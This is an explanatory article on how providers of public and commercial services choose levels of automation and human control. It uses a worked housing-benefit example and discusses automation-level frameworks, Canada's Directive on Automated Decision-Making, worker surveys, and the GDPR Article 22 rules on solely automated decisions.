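# Automation and human control in AI-assisted services: how the balance is chosen and what follows

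## Levels of automation and the people whose control is at stake

Automation in a service means that software does work that staff used to do or could do. Welfare offices, hospitals, ride-hailing companies and customer support desks all automate some of their work, but very few automate all of it. The provider (the company or public body that runs the service and is accountable for it) therefore has to choose which decisions software makes and which stay with people. Some of this software learns from data, and some, including in several of the best-documented cases, only applies fixed rules written by a programmer, but either kind can remove a person's control over a decision.

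Consider a claim for housing benefit. The claimant has lost working hours and sends in her payslips, and the office must decide whether to pay. It can organise that decision in four ways:

1. An officer reads the papers and decides.
2. Software reads them first and recommends an award or a refusal, and the officer decides.
3. Software decides, and its decision takes effect after two days unless an officer vetoes it.
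4. Software decides and the letter goes out.

The rules on who qualifies can be the same in all four. But suppose the software misreads a payslip and wrongly marks a claim for refusal. If the software only recommends, the mistake reaches the claimant only if an officer agrees with it. If staff hold a veto, the mistake reaches the claimant unless an officer notices it within two days. If the software acts alone, the refusal goes out without any action by staff, and the claimant is the first person who could notice the mistake.

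### Ten levels, written for undersea vehicles

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviews how a human operator and a computer could together work the arms and sensors of a remote undersea vehicle. It describes ten levels of automation, from full human control to full computer control. The middle column below closely follows the plain wording of these levels in the textbook chapter *Automation* (Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta, 2025). The right-hand column applies the levels to the benefit decision.

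| Level | What the computer does | The benefit claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance | The officer works from the papers |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The screen lists every possible outcome |
| 3 | Offers a narrowed selection | The screen lists the two or three likeliest outcomes |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen recommends refusal |
| 5 | Acts if the human approves | The officer clicks "approve" and the letter goes out |
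| 6 | Gives the human a set time to veto, then acts | The letter goes out in two days unless an officer stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the human | The letter goes out and the officer gets a notice |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked | The letter goes out and the officer can look it up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to | The officer hears only of cases that the software flags |
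| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the human | The letter goes out and no officer hears of it |

The steps between levels are uneven. At level 5 a refusal needs an officer's approval, so it is held up if the officer is off sick. At level 6 it takes effect unless the officer objects, so the same absence lets it through. Levels 7 to 10 all leave the decision to software and differ only in what staff learn afterwards. That difference matters when somebody has to reverse a wrong refusal, because an office at level 10 would first hear of the problem from the person it had refused.

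The scale also includes only one human. That is reasonable for an undersea vehicle, since the operator is the only person giving it orders and it acts on the seabed rather than on another person. But a benefit claim involves an officer and a claimant, and "informs the human" could mean either of them.

### One level for each stage of the work

A second difficulty is that a service does several things before it decides anything. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting on the decision. Each stage can have its own level of automation. The stages follow a simple model of how a person handles information, from sensing to response.

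In the benefit office, gathering means getting the claimant's wage records, and analysis means working out her monthly income from them. The decision is whether to pay her, and the action is sending the payment or a refusal letter.

Two hypothetical offices divide the work differently between software and officers. In the first, software fetches the wage records and works out the income with nobody checking (level 7 at both stages), then recommends an outcome (level 4). An officer decides, and the payment system carries out the decision (level 7). In the second, officers collect the payslips and work out the income by hand (level 1 at both stages). Software then decides by applying the entitlement rules to their figure, and sends the letter (level 7 at both stages).

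Giving each office a single automation level can misrepresent how much control its staff have. Most people would probably choose the level of the decision, which makes the first office look like the one that people run. But suppose a wage record belonging to somebody with the same name gets into the file. The officer in the first office sees a finished income figure and a recommendation that follows correctly from it, and has little reason to doubt either. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output when other evidence shows it to be wrong, makes doubt even less likely. An officer in the second office has handled the payslips and would quite likely have noticed that the employer was the wrong one. Averaging the levels doesn't solve the problem. The second office averages exactly 4, the same as an office where software suggests and staff decide at every stage, and an average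 means very little anyway because the levels are ranks.

Analysis and decision are easy to confuse because both happen inside the same program. Hornbæk and colleagues separate them on the grounds that a system that decides must contain assumptions, stated or not, about costs and values. For example, a benefits office has to choose how sure it should be before it refuses a claim, and if it refuses every doubtful one, it treats a wrongful payment as worse than a wrongful refusal. An officer makes that trade-off with each claim, perhaps without noticing, but in software somebody makes it once for everyone, and it may look like a technical setting.

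### Five roles for the user of an AI agent

Newer scales start from the person's part in the work. The Human Agency Scale, for instance, grades tasks by how much human involvement they need. For AI agents, meaning AI systems that use tools to take a series of actions towards a goal, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role left to the user:

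- An operator plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
- A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over the agent's part at any time.
- A consultant gives feedback and direction while the agent plans and does the work. The user can pause the agent and ask for changes, but may have no means of taking over directly.
- An approver hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle or needs a signature for a consequential act.
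- An observer can read the log and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other means of control.

Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, adapt these roles to public offices. Their collaborator is an official who edits a permit assessment that the agent drafted. Their approver receives a complete case file, and the agent waits for sign-off before it writes anything to the record. They also change the observer's role without saying so. Their observer can intervene in the work, while the original observer can only shut it down. In a benefit office, an observer who can intervene could stop a single refusal, but one who can only shut down the work would have to stop every payment due that day.

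Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is *designed* to operate without user involvement. Their main claim, which they draw from this definition, is that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. To support it, they describe how a single agent, with the same model, tools and request (a research report on the use of generative AI in the United States), would behave at each of the five levels. They did not test these descriptions in an experiment, but the claim hardly needs one. An office can buy the most capable agent on the market and make it ask before every step, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple, well-defined job. A provider that lets an agent act without user involvement has therefore chosen to do so, and the agent's capability does not explain that choice.

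Their proposal for measuring autonomy fits this less well. An evaluator would run the agent on test tasks with no help, then add user involvement round by round until the agent passes a set threshold, and assign a level based on how much help it needed. But if a developer built an agent to run alone and it failed without help, the test would give it a low level of autonomy. The test measures how much help the agent needs to succeed, which is close to a measure of capability.

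The same paper separates autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which in practice depends heavily on the agent's tools. An agent that runs all day unsupervised but can call only a calculator has a lot of autonomy and little agency. Another agent may have many tools but ask its user for feedback as it goes. In the benefit office, the first could be a program that adds up incomes overnight, and the second an agent that can issue payments but checks with an officer before each one.

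Safin and Balta reply that a regulated service cannot set an agent's autonomy and reach independently. The more autonomy an agent has, the fewer chances a person has to correct its errors, so its reach must be limited to what it can do reliably alone. The law also requires human involvement as consequences grow. They would accept an agent that scans new legislation unsupervised if it can only read, or one with power over official records if an official triggers each step. They consider an agent that files procurement documents by itself from start to finish the hardest to justify. Their curves of equally workable designs are illustrative and not based on a formula or data.

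An office does not have to choose between the two papers. It can combine any level of autonomy with any set of tools, though many of the combinations are a bad idea. Safin and Balta's most useful addition may be the smaller point that whether an action can be undone depends on the action, not on who approved it. A pending case note is easy to amend, while reversing a submitted filing takes a formal cancellation or an appeal.

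### Can automation and human control both be high?

On the ten-level scale, more automation always means less human control. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, considers this a mistake that designers then build into their products. He puts automation and human control on separate axes and argues that good design can often achieve a high level of both. He also notes that Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

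His phone camera example shows how software can do most of the work while the user still decides what the picture will be. The camera sets focus and aperture and compensates for shaking hands. The user sees the picture before taking it, and if the camera has focused on a bush, the user can touch the screen to move the focus to the friend standing behind it.

It matters that the preview is immediate and that a bad photograph does no harm. A benefit claimant typically has neither advantage, but an office could offer something close to them with an online form that shows the likely award as she fills it in, displays the wage record behind the figure, and lets her dispute that record before anyone decides. Such a form would automate more of the work than a paper one and give her more control.

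Shneiderman is less fair to the four-stage model, which he reads as implying that full automation is the goal. Parasuraman and colleagues offered it as a basis for deciding which functions to automate *and to what extent*, reasoning that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

Airbags are a harder case for Shneiderman because they have to inflate before the driver can react, so giving the driver more control would make them worse. He accepts this and groups them with pacemakers and implantable defibrillators, where nobody has time to intervene and safety has to come from careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use. Engineers still exercise real human control over an airbag, but they do so months before a crash.

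Lack of time does not justify every design that shuts people out. Shneiderman's example of excessive automation is MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX. Its designers believed it could not fail, so the manual did not describe it and nobody trained the pilots to switch to manual override. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), a restatement of his framework, treats too much human control as a separate risk from too much automation. An officer with complete freedom to refuse claims, for example, can refuse people he dislikes.

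The difficulty with benefit claims is their volume, since they do not need an answer in milliseconds. Suppose that software can decide 6,000 claims a day, and that the office has twenty officers who can each read thirty files properly in that time. Together they will read 600, or 10 per cent. If a better screen shows the payslip beside the income figure and each officer can read sixty files, 80 per cent of the claims will still go out unread. If the office insists on a careful reading of every file, it will decide only 1,200 claims a day. At this volume, automation and staff control over individual cases do conflict, and better interface design only raises the number of claims at which the conflict begins.

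Shneiderman is right that more automation does not have to mean less human control, and a designer who assumes it does will overlook products like digital cameras, which offer high levels of both. It is harder to say how far his two axes can guide the design of a particular service. He lists objective measures of control and autonomy as future work, and without them, whether a service is "high" on either axis is a matter of judgement.

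### The control of staff and the control of the person served

The camera has one user, but a service involves both the staff who run it and the people it serves. Either group can have control, and one group's control can change while the other's stays the same.

Staff have control through discretion, which is room to judge a case within the rules, and override, which is the power to replace the system's outcome. For the person served, control can mean choice, for example between the online form and an appointment with an officer. It can also mean consent, which she can give or withhold before the office fetches her wage records, and recourse, which is the means to get a decision explained, corrected or reversed.

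The level of automation does not determine how much control a claimant has. If an officer decides every claim by hand but gives no reasons and hears no appeals, the office is at level 1 and the claimant has no control. She has much more control if software decides her claim but the office shows her the wage record and corrects any errors in it the same day.

The frameworks tend to have a single role for "the human" or "the user". Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request. In an online benefit service that would be the claimant, while the person with the approver's power would normally be an officer. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) requires that human choices really shape the outcome. In its example, a physician who disputes a diagnosis must be able to change it, and the change must take effect. The example doesn't include a patient who disputes the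 diagnosis. The paper also classes basic customer support as low-risk work in which software can have full authority to decide. A refused refund may well be routine for the company, but not for a customer who needed the money for rent.

Patient-controlled analgesia, which Shneiderman uses to compare designs, transfers some control from nurses to patients. A patient recovering from surgery squeezes a trigger to get a dose of pain relief from a pump. The pump refuses further doses during a lockout, typically of six to ten minutes, and caps the total over one to four hours. Within those limits, the patient decides when to take the next dose, which a nurse would otherwise decide. In the more automated version that Shneiderman prefers, the patient still asks for relief when she wants it, but sensors and machine learning choose the size of the dose. Staff control moves further from the bedside,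 to a hospital control centre where staff supervise hundreds of pumps at once. Shneiderman adds that such pumps carry dangers for young and old patients, so giving the person served more control does not automatically make her safer.

The opposite trade-off is also possible. When an office connects its system to wage records and stops asking claimants for permission, its officers get better information, but claimants lose the chance to consent.

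### In, on and over the loop

Three phrases describe the human's role, though usage varies. With a human in the loop, no outcome takes effect until a person has acted on that case. With a human on the loop, the software acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human over the loop, a person sets the goals and limits and reviews overall results, without following individual cases.

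On the ten-level scale, a human is "in the loop" at every level up to 5. The officer with the two-day veto is "on the loop". Both phrases usually refer to staff, so a provider can truthfully advertise a human in the loop and still give the claimant no way to reach one.

The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) describes how automation was creating more and more jobs in which people watch a system, with very high responsibility and very little to do. People in the loop are busier, but they don't necessarily control anything. Liu and Xu reserve the term "meaningful human control" for arrangements in which people can understand how the system decides, intervene effectively, and answer for the result. The term came out of the debate on autonomous weapons and still has no agreed definition. An officer who has forty seconds per file and sees only the software's recommendation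 is in the loop, but would struggle to understand how the system decides.

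## Dividing a service into steps and choosing a level for each

A benefit claim passes through roughly seven steps: intake, evidence, assessment, decision, notice, execution and appeal. The four-stage model of gathering, analysing, deciding and acting has no separate place for intake, notice or appeal, although these are the points at which the claimant deals with the office directly. A provider that wants to choose its levels deliberately can take the seven steps in order and ask five questions about each:

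- How much harm does a wrong output do, and to whom?
- Can the office undo it, and how long would that take?
- How easily can a person tell that the output is wrong?
- How many cases arrive, and how soon does each need an answer?
- Does the rule call for judgement, or would everyone who reads it reach the same answer?

The questions serve different purposes, and adding up the answers as points would hide this. Harm and reversibility determine how much protection a step needs. The European Union's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2026), likewise advises that oversight should fit the context and level of risk. The answer to the question about checking determines whether a reviewer can provide that protection. An officer who sees only a finished income figure can't, so the office should show her the payslips or ask the claimant to confirm the figure. Volume and urgency indicate how much staff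 time and waiting a human decision would involve. They can justify automating a step that is otherwise suitable, but a long queue doesn't make a wrongful refusal less harmful.

It can be hard to tell whether a rule calls for judgement. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* helps federal departments tell the difference by giving examples of both kinds. Applying an age limit of 18 set in the regulations needs no judgement, and neither does checking that an applicant has filled in every mandatory field. Estimating the probability of fraud and matching records from several sources both need judgement. Record matching needs it, even though it looks clerical, because somebody has to decide how alike two names must be before the software treats them as one person.

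The office should split a step when the answers differ for different parts of it. For example, paying and refusing a claim both belong to the decision step, but a wrongful payment costs the office money, while a claimant who is wrongly refused can lose her home.

### The procedure in a municipal benefit office

An invented municipal office receives 300 housing benefit claims a week, 210 from people with steady wages and 90 from people with irregular income, such as cleaners on zero-hours contracts. The last column uses the ten-level scale. Up to level 5, nothing happens without an officer, while at level 7 the software acts first and then informs staff.

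| Step | Harm of an error | Undoing it | Checking it | Cases a week, urgency | Judgement | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | The claim stalls | Easy once noticed | Easy, from the receipt | 300, same day | None | 7 |
| Evidence | Another person's wages enter the file | Easy once noticed | Hard for an officer, easy for the claimant | 300, within days | Some, if names or dates differ | 7 for exact matches, 4 for others |
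| Assessment, steady wages | Wrong income, wrong award | Recalculate, pay arrears | Easy beside the payslips | 210, within days | None | 7 |
| Assessment, irregular income | Wrong income, wrong award | Recalculate, pay arrears | Slow, may need a phone call | 90, within days | A lot | 3 |
| Decision to pay, steady wages | A debt that the claimant must repay | Possible, but hard on her | Easy | 180, urgent | None | 7 |
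| All other decisions | Unpaid rent, perhaps eviction | Money can be repaid, a lost home cannot | Needs the whole file | 120, urgent | Often | 4 |
| Notice | The claimant misses the reason or the appeal deadline | New letter, new deadline | Easy | 300, same day | Only in the reasons for refusal | 7 for awards, 5 for refusals |
| Execution, new payment | Wrong account or amount | Usually possible | Easy | 240, urgent | None | 7 |
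| Execution, stopping a payment | Unpaid rent, perhaps eviction | Money can be repaid, a lost home cannot | Needs contact with the claimant | 15, seldom urgent | Often | 5 |
| Appeal | A wrongful refusal stands | Only in court | Slow | 10, within weeks | A lot | 1 |

At level 3, the software offers the officer two or three ways of averaging an irregular income, and she picks one. Stopping a payment is at level 5 rather than 6 so that no stop takes effect while the officer is away.

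The office also has to check that it has enough staff for these levels. Suppose four officers have 120 hours a week between them for casework, a claim or a decision to stop a payment takes 40 minutes, and an appeal takes two hours. The 120 claims that reach an officer need 80 hours, the appeals 20 and the stopped payments 10, which leaves 10 hours for mismatched records and phone calls. Of those 120 claims, 30 are from people with steady wages whom the software would have refused. The safeguard of having officers decide these 30 claims takes 20 hours a week.

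The office should also note what the claimant can do at each step. She gets a receipt at intake and can reach an officer at appeal. Showing her the wage record probably helps most, since she, unlike an officer, knows who employs her.

Urgency can also raise the level of automation for one outcome but not the other. If a claimant faces eviction on Friday, the office could let software release a provisional payment at once but still require an officer for a refusal.

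### The case for automating more and the case for automating less

Officers are slower than software. If the invented office decided everything by hand, its officers would have 90 hours a week left for new claims after handling appeals and stopped payments, enough to decide 135 of the 300 that arrive each week. The other 165 would join a queue, and after four weeks 660 claims would be waiting, which is nearly five weeks' work. For somebody whose rent is due, a correct award that arrives five weeks late does much of the same harm as a wrongful refusal.

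Officers are also inconsistent. Two officers can average the same payslips differently, and the same officer can do it differently from one day to the next. Software gives identical claims identical answers, and a change in its rules reaches every claimant on the same day. Officers also misread figures, and may treat a foreign surname with more suspicion without noticing it. The office can test software for that prejudice much more easily than it can test a person, by rerunning ten thousand old claims with only the surnames changed and comparing the results. When it finds a mistake in the software, it can correct one rule, search its records for everybody affected and pay them arrears. An officer's mistakes are scattered through years of files, and the office may never find them. Leaving a step to people therefore needs justification as much as automating it does.

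The same uniformity is the main argument for automating less. In a 2026 commentary, Ramos, a former senior UNESCO official, and Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister for digital transformation, point out that an AI agent's mistake can affect thousands of people before anyone notices, whereas a caseworker's mistake hurts one. When officers disagree with each other, a supervisor or a claimant's lawyer may spot the contradictory decisions, but many identical wrongful refusals are harder to detect because they look like policy.

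Designers can also build prejudice into software. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, according to the same commentary, the system treated dual nationality and foreign-sounding names as risk factors. A test that swapped names and nationalities would have exposed this, but somebody has to run it and act on the result. Software also misses facts that the form has no field for. A payslip may show an unusually high wage because the claimant covered for a sick colleague that month, but an officer can ring her to find out why.

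Ramos and Stojmenova Duh also argue that automated decisions reverse the burden of proof, so that the claimant has to prove a refusal wrong instead of the state having to justify it. This is hardest for people with little time, money or legal help. But a human officer who gives no reasons puts the claimant in the same position, so the argument is mainly an objection to automation without explanations or a working appeal.

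Speed and consistency matter most where the rule is fixed and there are many claims, as with steady wages. Mass error matters most where claims are wrongly refused. Prejudice is harder for the procedure to address, because officers have the most room for it where the rule calls for judgement, and the table leaves those steps to them. The office could leave these decisions with officers but use software to compare refusal rates between officers and between groups of claimants, and send unusual refusals to a second officer.

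Software can also speed up work without automating the decision. Wulf, Meierhofer and Hannich (2025), in *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services*, cite research on more than 5,000 customer support agents, whose productivity rose by 15 per cent on average when software suggested what to do during their chats. If that gain carried over to benefit claims, which is far from certain, the officers would process 155 new claims a week by hand, and nearly half of the claims would still join the queue.

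### Canada's four impact levels

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to assess a system before launch, and the result determines how much of the decision-making they must leave to people. The directive covers fixed rules as well as machine learning, and partial as well as full automation. It applies even to a system that only summarises a client's file for the officer who decides on eligibility, so having an officer make the final decision doesn't exempt a department from the assessment.

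The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire. Its 65 risk questions are worth up to 169 points and cover the system, its data, the decision, and the effects on people's rights, health and income, including how long the effects last and whether they are reversible. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation, such as consultations, audit trails and a recourse process. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points deducts 15 per cent from its risk score. The resulting percentage determines the impact level. The department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, publishes the final result, and reviews it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

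| Impact level | Score | Typical effects | Who decides (2023 text) | Who approves the system (2023 text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, reversible and brief | Software may decide alone | No approval needed |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, probably reversible, short-term | Software may decide alone | No approval needed |
| III | 51–75% | High, hard to reverse, ongoing | A person makes the final decision, with set points for human intervention before it | The department's deputy head |
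| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible, perpetual | A person makes the final decision, with set points for human intervention before it | The Treasury Board |

The secretariat amended the directive in 2025. Departments had until 24 June 2026 to make older systems comply, according to The Button Newsletter's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*. The score bands above are current, and human involvement still increases with the level, but the last two columns show the rules before the amendment. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of the amendment, kept the distinction between levels II and III and proposed new duties at all four levels. At levels I and II, staff would take part in quality assurance and be able to override the system. At levels III and IV, they would also review its output for accuracy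 and appropriateness. Departments would have to record overrides and complaints and use them to find faults. The adopted wording may differ from the draft, so a department should check the amended directive for its exact duties.

The directive doesn't bind a municipal office, but the office can reuse the questionnaire under an open licence. Suppose its benefit system scores 90 risk points. That is 53 per cent of 169, which puts it at level III, where the 2023 rules would require an officer to make the final decision. If the office also earns 62 mitigation points, its score falls to 76.5, or 45 per cent, and software may decide alone. The deduction can remove the requirement for an officer's decision from any system with roughly 86 to 99 risk points. This is partly justified, because better data and a good appeal route do reduce the harm from wrongful refusals. But the office would lose the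 officer's decision, and an appeal route helps only after the refusal has been sent.

Adding up points also dilutes the most serious risks. The questions about the decision and its impact carry 60 points, and the questions about data carry 55. A system with the worst possible answers on the decision and its impact, and no points elsewhere, would score 36 per cent and come out at level II. Any real system would score some points elsewhere, but even the most serious decision needs about 26 of them to reach level III. A department that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score, which can also lower the system's level. Peer review, which starts at level II, may catch some of these problems. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* recommends including people from affected groups where possible.

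The directive exempts calculations and straightforward rules that the law lays down. A calculation that requires no judgement is a good candidate for automation, but it still needs testing, because a wrong constant in a rent formula could underpay every claimant.

The questionnaire is also limited because it gives one level to a whole project, while the benefit office needs to treat paying and refusing differently. The impact level works best as a minimum. It determines whether a person must make the final decision, but the office still has to decide which earlier steps need a person.

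### Factors from technical support

Wulf and colleagues take their factors from technical support, where the person served might be a machine operator with a broken machine. They analysed public material about products from Microsoft, Salesforce and ServiceNow, and derived six modes of working:

- Human-augmented: staff do all the work, and software supplies information.
- Human-in-command: software drafts a solution, and a person must approve it.
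- Human-in-the-process: software runs the workflow but stops at fixed points for a human task.
- Human-in-the-loop: software works alone and refers a case to a person when its confidence is low.
- Human-on-the-loop: software works alone while a supervisor watches and can step in.
- Human-out-of-the-loop: software does everything.

Their "human-in-the-loop" is weaker than the common meaning, because an error that the software makes with high confidence goes straight to the customer.

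Wulf and colleagues list four factors that guide the choice of mode: the complexity and novelty of the task, the risk from an error, the system's reliability and how far staff trust it, and the workload and alertness of the people involved. The first two overlap with the questions about judgement and harm, but reliability and alertness are useful additions. The benefit office's table depended on the unstated assumptions that software gets steady wages right, which the office would have to test, and that officers stay attentive. Wulf and colleagues note that approving every output demands the most attention per case, and that supervising a very reliable system carries a risk of automation bias. Their list has no separate factor for whether a person can verify the output or for the customer's own control.

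The taxonomy is more useful for describing the modes than for choosing between them. Wulf and colleagues leave comparing the modes in real operations to future research, and they give no source for their claim that full automation requires more than 95 per cent accuracy. At 95 per cent accuracy, nine of the 180 awards that the benefit office's software makes alone each week would be wrong.

Their examples also show that the factors do little to determine the level of automation. In their hypothetical workflow on ServiceNow's platform, a manager has to approve sending a technician to a faulty machine, partly because of the cost. In their Microsoft example, software books the technician and orders the parts without human approval. The task and the risk look much the same in both examples, and the main difference is how somebody set up the workflow.

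### Who sets the level in practice

Legislators can forbid full automation of some decisions, and a central government can set binding rules for its own departments, as Canada's does. Within those limits, managers and buyers choose how much to automate, sometimes without asking whether to automate at all. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026), a memo for US state governments, criticises leaders who accept claims about AI's benefits at face value and move straight to deciding how to introduce it. The memo is advocacy, not a survey, so it is weak evidence of how common this is.

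Vendors set levels through defaults. ServiceNow's support chatbot passes a conversation to a person when its confidence score falls below a threshold, typically around 60 per cent according to Wulf and colleagues. A buyer can change the threshold, but keeping the default lets the vendor decide how often customers reach a person. The score measures confidence that the chatbot has understood the request, not whether its answer is right.

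Some providers choose a level without realising it. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, spoke with 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. It concluded that many employers who automate recruitment were probably relying on decisions with no meaningful human involvement, and that employers did not realise this, according to the legal publisher Chambers.

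Staff who do the work seem to have the least say, although the evidence is thin. Canada's questionnaire gives only 10 of its 77 mitigation points for consultation. A department needs 62 points for the full deduction and can get 67 from the other mitigation questions, so it can qualify without consulting anybody.

### What workers want

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, a Stanford study, asked workers directly. They introduced the Human Agency Scale, which has five levels:

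- H1: the AI agent handles the task entirely on its own.
- H2: the agent needs minimal human input to perform at its best.
- H3: the agent and the person are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
- H4: the agent needs human input to complete the task.
- H5: the agent cannot function without continuous human involvement.

Between January and May 2025, 1,500 workers in 104 occupations rated a total of 844 tasks from their own jobs. Fifty-two AI experts rated the same tasks for what was technically feasible, with at least two experts rating each task.

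Workers and experts chose the same level for only 26.9 per cent of tasks. Workers chose more human involvement than the experts considered necessary for 47.5 per cent, and less for about a quarter. H3 was the workers' most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. Still, for 46.1 per cent of tasks, workers' average answer favoured letting AI do the whole task, even after the survey had prompted them to think about losing their jobs. The most common reason for favouring automation was to free up time for more valuable work.

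Shao and colleagues call the workers' ratings desired levels, but the workers were rating how much collaboration "would be needed" to complete the task effectively. A worker who answered H4 may have expected the software to fail, without wanting more control for its own sake. The experts agreed only moderately (0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so part of the mismatch may be noise. They were also judging the systems of early 2025, and Shao and colleagues expect the feasible levels to shift as AI improves.

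The study is still useful to a provider because its questions are about individual tasks rather than whole jobs. Both groups associated H5 tasks with communication between people, which fits the benefit office's choice to automate the arithmetic for steady wages and leave the phone call about irregular income to an officer. But the survey covers only the people who do the work, and a claimant might well prefer an instant automated award to a long wait for an officer, even if the officer enjoys assessing claims.

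### Half of government services in two years

The government of the United Arab Emirates set the level from above in April 2026, when it announced a plan to run half of its services on AI agents within two years. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh call the plan reckless. They quote its description of AI as an "executive partner" that "analyzes, decides, executes, and improves in real time", and add that this is to happen without human intervention. On the ten-level scale, that is level 7 or higher from assessment to execution.

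They base much of their criticism on earlier failures in the Netherlands, Australia and the United States, each involving a single system in a single agency. These cases are good evidence of what happens when people can't get a wrong decision corrected, but weaker evidence of how AI agents would perform in the services that the Emirates choose, since the technology is different and some services carry much less risk than welfare payments.

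Their objection to how the government will measure success is harder to answer. The government plans to evaluate ministries by "speed of adoption" and "mastery of AI", so a ministry has a reason to begin with whatever it can automate fastest. That may do no harm at first, because renewing a parking permit is quick to automate and mistakes are easy to correct. But renewing a parking permit and refusing a residence permit count equally towards a target of 50 per cent, and a ministry that is behind in the second year will have to consider riskier services.

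The invented benefit office lets software make 180 of its 300 decisions, or 60 per cent, and leaves every refusal to an officer. It reached that share by assessing each step, whereas the Emirates' ministries start with a target share and have two years to find services that fit it.

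## Where the law requires a human decision

The hypothetical benefit office set its levels by weighing harm, reversibility, staff time and the need for judgement, but the law restricts some of these choices. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, data protection law forbids some decisions by software alone and attaches conditions to others. These rules apply to fixed formulas as well as machine learning, because they depend on whether a decision uses personal data and how it affects the person.

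To find out which levels are open to it, a provider has to settle five points in order: whether there is a decision at all, whether its effect is legal or similarly significant, whether it is solely automated, whether an exception permits it, and which safeguards then apply. (Canada's directive uses an impact score for a similar purpose.)

A French law of 1978 barred courts from relying solely on automated processing for rulings that assessed human behaviour (Rijo, *Explaining automated decision-making*, 2026). An EU directive extended this restriction to other decisions in 1995. Its successor, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since May 2018.

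### Which decisions count

Article 22 covers decisions "based solely on automated processing, including profiling" that have legal effects for a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as whether they will repay a loan.

An award, a refusal or a stopped payment is a decision in this sense because it changes the claimant's legal position by settling what the benefit office owes her. Many other steps in the service, such as when the office's software fetches her wage record, are not decisions because they change nothing for her yet. Decisions in the claimant's favour also count. Guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2017 give both the grant and the denial of housing benefit as examples of a legal effect. The 180 awards that the office's software makes alone each week are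 therefore covered.

"Similarly significant" is vaguer. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. Most targeted advertising is not significant enough to qualify. A customer support chatbot that refuses a refund is harder to classify, since losing ten euros is trivial for most customers but losing a month's rent could be serious.

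### What makes a decision solely automated

The 2017 guidelines require human involvement to be meaningful and "not a token review". Otherwise, a literal reading of "solely" would let a provider escape the rule by having somebody click "approve". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome, and has to consider the relevant data.

In the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) set out similar tests in its earlier guidance on AI and data protection:

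- Reviewers check the system's recommendation and do not apply it as a matter of routine.
- They have real influence on the decision, including the authority and competence to go against the recommendation.
- They weigh up and interpret the recommendation, consider all the available input data, and take other relevant factors into account.

An officer who has 40 seconds per file and sees only the recommendation would fail the last of these tests, whatever her formal authority. The officers in the invented office have 40 minutes per claim and the whole file, so they should pass if they use the time.

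The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) is rewriting its guidance to reflect a change in UK law. It has put a draft dated 31 March, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), out for consultation. The draft still uses meaningful human involvement to distinguish solely automated decisions from others, and has a separate section on what "solely" means. The ICO plans to withdraw the previous version once the new one is final, and to build on the new one in a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

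Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations* (2026), an analysis by a compliance vendor, points out that a review before a decision takes effect can stop it from being solely automated, while a later appeal doesn't change how the original decision was made. This makes the two-day veto at level 6 legally risky. An officer who opens the file and lets the refusal stand has arguably taken part in the decision, but if she never opens it, the decision was solely automated.

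### When a score is itself the decision

Sometimes one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a bank with a score for a loan applicant, and the bank refused the loan. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the agency described its method only in general terms and argued that the bank had made the decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument in December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges also wanted applicants to be able to find out how they were scored. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision,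 the applicant could demand an explanation only from the bank, which didn't know how the score worked.

The ruling can apply well beyond credit. Suppose the benefit office buys a fraud score from a vendor, and its officers refuse 196 of the 200 claims with the highest scores. On the ten-level scale this is level 4, where software suggests and a person decides. Legally, however, the vendor's score could well count as the decision, and the vendor would then need its own exception.

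Whether officers make the decision depends on how they use the score, so the office can't settle this when it designs the system. Counting how often officers disagree with the score doesn't settle it either. They might refuse 98 per cent of those claims because they trust the score, or because they examine each file and the score is nearly always right. The court set no percentage, so an office that wants to show that its officers decide needs records of what they looked at.

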